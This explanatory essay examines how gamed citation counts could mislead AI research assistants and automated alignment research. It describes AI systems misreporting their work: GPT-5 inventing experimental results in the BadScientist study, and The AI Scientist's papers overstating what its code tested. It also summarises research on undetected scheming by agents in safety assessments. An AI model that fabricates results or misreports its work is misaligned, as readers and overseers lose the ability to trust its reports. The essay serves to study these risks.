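Indexes also have trouble with new ways of publishing. The biology journal *eLife* publishes papers with an assessment of their evidence, even when it judges that evidence "incomplete" or "inadequate". According to Retraction Watch's *eLife won’t get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024), Clarivate agreed to index only the other papers, and it gives *eLife* no impact factor because it covers only part of the journal. An AI tool that required an impact factor would therefore reject even the *eLife* papers that Clarivate indexes.

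These drawbacks could grow. Clarivate's editor-in-chief told *China Science Daily* that a few top journals may keep strict review before publication, while much routine research goes straight to preprint servers. She also said that high citation no longer means high quality, and recommended trusting journals that meet Clarivate's 24 criteria. Clarivate sells access to its selection of those journals, so it has a financial interest in this advice. Selection is also imperfect, since the citation mill that Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with advertised 14 journals covered by Scopus.

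As a compromise, an AI assistant could search widely but count only citations from curated sources. Scopus does something similar by listing preprints but leaving them out of its citation counts. An obscure preprint could then appear in a review without raising another paper's count. The assistant would have to treat a new paper's count of zero as missing information, not as a sign of poor quality.

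### Ignore the metrics and judge the content

The argument for ignoring citation counts is that a claim's truth does not depend on who has cited it. Human experts rely on these counts partly because they cannot read everything, but a language model can read far more. If assistants ignored the counts, buying citations would no longer influence them, and unknown authors could compete on the strength of their work.

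A language model may not recognize bad work. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers on AI topics without running any experiments. GPT-5 invented the results and used either one of five techniques or all five to make them convincing. Three earlier OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers.

To set realistic pass marks, the researchers had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the stricter mark so that the share of papers passing came closest to the conference's 32% acceptance rate. Papers that reached the looser mark had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by human reviewers.

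| Technique | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, looser mark | At least one model raised integrity concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Favourable comparisons only | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden flaw | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

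Invented papers that claimed exaggerated improvements passed about twice as often as real submissions to the conference. The models also passed some papers they had flagged as suspicious. o3 raised most of the concerns, but it passed between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged, depending on the technique.

The researchers then asked the models to check for fabrication while reviewing a set of 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers with a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, since half the papers were real.

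As a detector, o3 flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than chance on this test. If one paper in ten were invented, o3 would flag about 82 of the 100 invented papers in every 1,000, along with 404 of the 900 real ones, so only 17% of the papers it flagged would be invented.

Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could search the literature and run code, which these reviewers could not. The study also had no human reviewers, who might have accepted many of the same papers. But even a better model couldn't tell from the text alone that an author had invented a consistent set of numbers. Zhu and colleagues' research agents could search the web, but they still often repeated false claims that the same language models could identify when asked to check them.

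Jiang and colleagues recommend that a conference not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. Similarly, an AI assistant could avoid using a flagged paper to support a conclusion until it or its user has checked the evidence elsewhere.

### Proofs and code

Judging content works best when a machine can check the claim itself. In *BadScientist*, 35% of the papers with a flawed proof passed the stricter mark. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and would reject a proof with a missing step. Once a proof passes this check, the author's reputation and citation count no longer matter. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says it means and that the proof adds no assumptions.

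Rerunning code is useful but less conclusive. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one, the plan was to test several settings, but after later changes the code effectively tested only one, while the system's paper still described the full set. Anyone who ran the code and compared it with that paper could have found this.

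In the other case, a new training method improved accuracy but used more computing power, and the paper presented this as "improved training efficiency". Rerunning the code would have produced the same numbers, but the claim would still have been wrong. A rerun also cannot show whether the original data were real or whether the authors chose weak comparison methods.

Many important claims depend on evidence that nobody can quickly reproduce, such as a ten-year clinical trial. To judge these claims, an assistant needs information from outside the paper, and a citation count is one of the weaker kinds. The evidence supports using citation counts to help decide what to read first, provided the tool cleans them and caps their effect, but not to decide what to believe. When a language model compares findings, the tool could withhold the counts, which is more reliable than showing them and telling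 the model to ignore them.

### A procedure for checking a review

An AI-written review may cite 50 papers, but its main conclusion usually depends on a few claims. The claims to check first are the ones that would change that conclusion if they were false.

The reader should trace each of these claims to the paper that reports the experiment, data or proof, not just a later paper that mentions it, and read the relevant passage. Search tools often match papers by topic, so a search for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom can return a study that found no effect. Rasheed and colleagues cite tests in which between 40% and 80% of research agents' citations were accurate, depending on the system. If the claim rests on a proof or on code, the reader can look for a machine-checked version or run the code. For a clinical trial, they can look for the underlying data and a plan registered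 before the trial began.

The next step is to count independent groups instead of papers. Suppose a review cites seven papers as evidence that creatine improves memory. Four come from one laboratory and use the same participants, two are review articles that rely on those four, and one reports a separate trial by another team. The seven papers contain two independent results. Papers that share authors or data, or have nearly identical reference lists, should count as one group until there is evidence that they are separate. This also makes citation rings and paper mills less effective. A mill can still invent authors at different universities, so it is worth confirming that the people and institutions exist.

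An AI assistant should also check whether each decisive paper, or any of the main studies it relies on, has been retracted. OpenAlex flagged nearly all the retracted papers in Gracia's sample, so the assistant can do this automatically. It should repeat the check whenever someone reuses an old review, because a journal may retract a paper years after the review was written.

Finally, the tool should record why it chose each source. Many agents already log their searches and the papers they opened, but Rasheed and colleagues argue that such logs don't show which passage supports which claim. Running the agent again doesn't help much, because it may make different choices. They propose judging agents by four things: how many claims have a link to evidence, whether that evidence really supports them, whether the report reveals contradictory findings, and how much work it takes a reader to check.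 A record for the creatine example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Creatine improves memory in older adults |
| Evidence | The results passage of the separate trial, with a link |
| How the tool found it | Keyword search, ranked 34th |
| Why the tool chose it | The only trial independent of the first laboratory |
| Evidence against | One smaller trial that found no effect |
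| Independent groups in favour | 2 |
| Retraction check | None found, with the date of the check |
| Effect of citation count | None, because the paper also makes the list when the tool ignores citations |

To fill in the last row, the tool has to rank the papers twice, with and without citation counts. If a decisive paper makes the list only when the ranking uses citation counts, someone should check who cites it. Both rankings should use the same set of retrieved papers, because an assistant's results can vary between runs.

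## What does this mean for alignment research done with AI?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI companies are giving more research tasks to AI agents, and a leading proposal is to have agents do much of the alignment research too. Those agents would have to choose which earlier work to build on, and gamed citation counts could affect that choice.

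### How much research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

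IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them by type. Claude then studied how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how much of it AI did. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

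These figures cover AI research in general, of which alignment is only one part. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But an agent that works alone for several hours may choose its own background reading.

### A literature that indexes partly miss

Much alignment writing appears on arXiv, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and on AI companies' blogs. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites many such sources. The first 15 works in its alphabetical reference list are five arXiv papers, two forum posts, two posts on an Anthropic blog, two company reports on new models, a journal article, a 1962 research memorandum, an essay on a personal website and a podcast. One paper is a tiny sample, but a search limited to journals would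 miss nearly all of these works.

Open indexes probably miss much of it too. OpenAlex, for example, would normally have no record of a forum post without a DOI or repository copy, so it would not count the post's references either. A search found no study measuring how many forum or company blog posts scholarly indexes cover.

There are some indirect signs of gaps in the data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It combined OpenAlex with its own scraped data, presumably because OpenAlex alone was not enough. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which describes a tool for finding promising papers, audited citation data for several hundred papers in each of its fields, including AI safety. It concludes that gaps in the data limit any search that relies on citations alone.

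arXiv's 2025 rule on review and position papers may widen these gaps. Arguments about how alignment could fail often take the form of position papers, and authors who have no journal or conference acceptance may now post them on a blog instead. Other evidence stays inside companies. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

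A low citation count is therefore weaker evidence against an alignment essay than against a paper in, say, cancer research. Specialists may rely on work that an AI assistant ranks near the bottom or cannot find.

### A young field is cheap to distort

The field is also growing quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted AI safety papers, a broader category than alignment, at the research venues it examined. The venues accepted 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all their papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The 2025 papers outnumbered those from 2023 and 2024 combined (740), so most of the literature has had little time to collect citations.

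If an alignment topic had 40 papers averaging five citations each, a citation mill's $500 package of 100 citations would equal half the topic's total. Spread over ten papers by one author, the package would give each paper ten more citations, twice the topic's average. The same purchase would hardly be noticeable in a field whose main papers have thousands of citations.

### How models respond to prestige in alignment papers

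Jinadu and colleagues included "LLM Alignment" among the 25 topics in their swapped-credentials experiment. Swapping the metadata changed the models' recommendation on this topic in 27.3% of cases, the second-lowest rate and well below the 39.2% average. Inflating the metadata changed it in 21.9% of cases, almost exactly the 21.7% average.

The low rate for swapping is not very reassuring, because gaming resembles inflation more than swapping. But some of the changes were probably random. If chance alone altered a fifth of the choices, prestige would account for only a few points of either figure. The topic also had only ten questions, so one or two unusual ones could have shifted the result.

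Models may recognize the main alignment papers well enough to give less weight to their credentials, or the ten abstracts on each list may have differed more than those on other topics. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### AI-written submissions to a workshop

Many alignment researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. The field's main workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Its program chairs ran all of these papers and their reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a passage is AI-written. They split each text into chunks and calculated the share of chunks that Pangram scored above 0.75.

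The share of AI-written text rose from one edition to the next. Single-author papers also rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. More authors submitted several papers, and one person was first author on six. Both single-author papers and those by people with several first-author submissions contained more AI-written text than average.

Peer review still filtered these papers fairly well. More than 90% of the papers the workshop spotlighted had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged, and heavily AI-written papers were accepted much less often. Before review, the chairs checked abstracts with Pangram and searched every bibliography for made-up references. They read each paper that either check flagged and rejected 59 of the 801 for incomprehensible abstracts or grossly fabricated references.

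Pangram detects a style of writing, so its scores do not show who did the research. It would give a high score to a careful researcher's paper if a model had polished the English, and it might miss careless work if someone had rewritten the model's text. The chairs also did not try to separate the effect of AI tools from the natural growth of the field. Contaldi (2026) gives some reason to think natural growth matters. Submissions to arXiv began to grow faster between December 2025 and February 2026, after companies released models that could work for long periods on their own. The acceleration was strongest in mathematics and did not appear in arXiv's AI categories, though arXiv's own restrictions may have limited submissions there.

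The reviews are a bigger concern for AI research assistants. By 2026, Pangram flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews and every chunk in 17%. The chairs could compare an AI-written review with a human-written one for 24 heavily AI-written papers, and scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-written reviews. An assistant that ignored citations and had a language model judge each paper's content might be lenient in the same way. But the sample is small, and reviewers who hand the job to a model may also be less careful about what they tell it.

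This shows that weak documents are now easy to produce in this field too, and that authors can still post them elsewhere after a workshop rejects them. It is not evidence that anyone gamed citations.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal whose single-author papers increased 13-fold in one year, has responded by limiting submissions. Each author has an annual submission budget, and every paper uses part of the budget of each of its authors. A single-author paper uses half of its author's budget, so someone who always works alone can submit two a year. A nine-author paper uses one-ninth of each author's budget, so the same nine people can submit nine papers a year together. Active editors and reviewers get twice the budget.

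People cannot get around this limit by taking turns to submit, as they can with arXiv's monthly limit. Nine people could submit 18 papers a year separately, but only nine if each paper listed all nine as authors. But a lone author could go from two papers a year to nine by adding eight inactive co-authors, so the journal would still need to check that co-authors had contributed.

### Correlated errors in a safety assessment

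Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-run alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They imagine a company that uses one generation of agents to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

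The argument starts from the fact that nobody can measure alignment directly, because a company cannot safely put an agent in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they can infer about alignment from the results. These judgments have no clear answer key, and experts make systematic errors in them. Agents that learn from human feedback would tend to repeat the errors that human reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

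A safety assessment that combines many papers can go wrong even if each paper is right to within its stated uncertainty, because the papers may share a source of error. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases, and whole research programmes can depend on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find that a new agent is probably not scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how agents behave, they may all be wrong.

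Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that each paper reports one test, that an honest agent always passes, and that a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten becomes

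0.10 + 0.90 × 0.001 ≈ 10%

If scheming and honesty seemed equally likely beforehand, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1% when the tests are independent, but only to about 9% when they all depend on the same theory. Another hundred papers based on that theory would still leave the probability at about 9%.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues think that in alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake. AI also makes it easy to produce many papers, so the assessor has more hidden connections to find and reviewers have less time for each paper.

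### What a gamed ranking could add

Bowkis and colleagues do not discuss citation metrics. The following extension of their argument is an inference, and nobody has tested the whole chain:

1. An author buys citations for career reasons. One of the papers that gains them reports that a certain probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, reliably detects deception. The result is wrong.
2. An AI research assistant that ranks partly by citations moves this paper high enough for its language model to read it.
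3. Agents on ten different projects use the assistant, find the paper and believe it.
4. Each project uses the probe to look for signs of scheming in a new agent, and each finds none.
5. Whoever writes the safety assessment sees ten projects with different experiments and counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

The probe's reliability has the same role here as the shared theory in the example above. The author did not intend to influence a safety assessment, and the agents reported their results honestly.

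A company could reduce errors from shared weights by using models from several developers, but that would not help here if all the models searched Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex and ranked the results in similar ways. The common source would also be hard to spot, because a paper's reference list doesn't show how the agent found each work. The assessor could notice that all ten projects cite the probe paper, but citing the same standard tool is normal in any field.

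The assessor might try to simplify the task by having an agent pick out a few key papers. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the assessor would then have to work out whether to trust the agent's selection, instead of how to combine correlated evidence. If the agent chose by citation count, the ten projects' own references would make the probe paper look even more important.

Several of these steps could fail. The assistant might not rank papers by citations, or might cap their effect. The agents might also be less likely to accept a gamed paper than the planted documents described earlier, which were written to fit each question. Any project that first tested the probe on a model known to deceive would probably find that the probe did not work.

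Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering, in which the assessor maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The map could include the search tool and index that each project used. The assessor could then ask whether the conclusion would still hold if one widely used source turned out to be false.

### Work that experiments can check

Much automated alignment research depends less on reading than this argument assumes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe agents that get their results from experiments. The researchers chose ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on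 a small model. A separate evaluator scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had not been told about. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

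In this system, a paper with bought citations and a useless method could waste an agent's time, but the method would score badly and the agents would move on. Chen and colleagues similarly reply to Bowkis and colleagues that fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person.

The agents relied on the literature for ideas. Before each run, four other agents searched the web and wrote a survey of earlier methods, which all five researcher agents shared. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the researcher agents proposed followed an approach from one 2023 paper, and for power seeking, 95% used a single family of training methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. On some faults, though, the agents switched to another approach once it scored better.

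In one test, each of the five agents began with a different human idea for making a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The different starting points made the agents' proposals more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 proposed methods.

Agents with a survey also seemed to do better. In a test on sycophancy without web access, they closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20.7% for agents without a survey. The difference could be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single run and scores varied by more than this between repeated runs. If the effect is real, a survey distorted by gaming could make the agents less productive without making their results false.

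A false paper about measurement would be more dangerous than one about a training method, because its error would carry over into the experiments. Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. When agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). In the main experiment, people had chosen several benchmarks for each fault and inspected examples from each by hand. If agents instead chose benchmarks from the most-cited papers, gamed citations could affect the measure of success for the whole project.

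Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to alignment problems that nobody can score this way. Bowkis and colleagues worry about those problems, where an agent has to rely more on judgment and on what others have written.

### What specialists would notice

Alignment is still a small enough field that many specialists know its main papers and authors. They might well ask why an unfamiliar paper had 100 citations, and they don't need citation counts to find the important work on forums. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people there also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

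A specialist's knowledge of the literature protects reviews of well-known questions better than reviews of new ones. Nobody expects to recognize every recent paper on a narrow topic, and a few bought citations can boost those papers most. Keeping up also gets harder as the field grows. The workshop's chairs are experts in mechanistic interpretability, yet they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. As agents do more of the work, a specialist may see only the finished result and a long list of sources.

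### Is there a documented case?

None of the studies discussed here documents a case in which gamed metrics misled alignment research. The arXiv search described earlier found no such case in any field, but it did not look specifically for alignment cases or cover forums and company blogs. A case could also be hard to recognize, since the researchers would have to discover both that a source was wrong and that their agents had found it because of gamed metrics.
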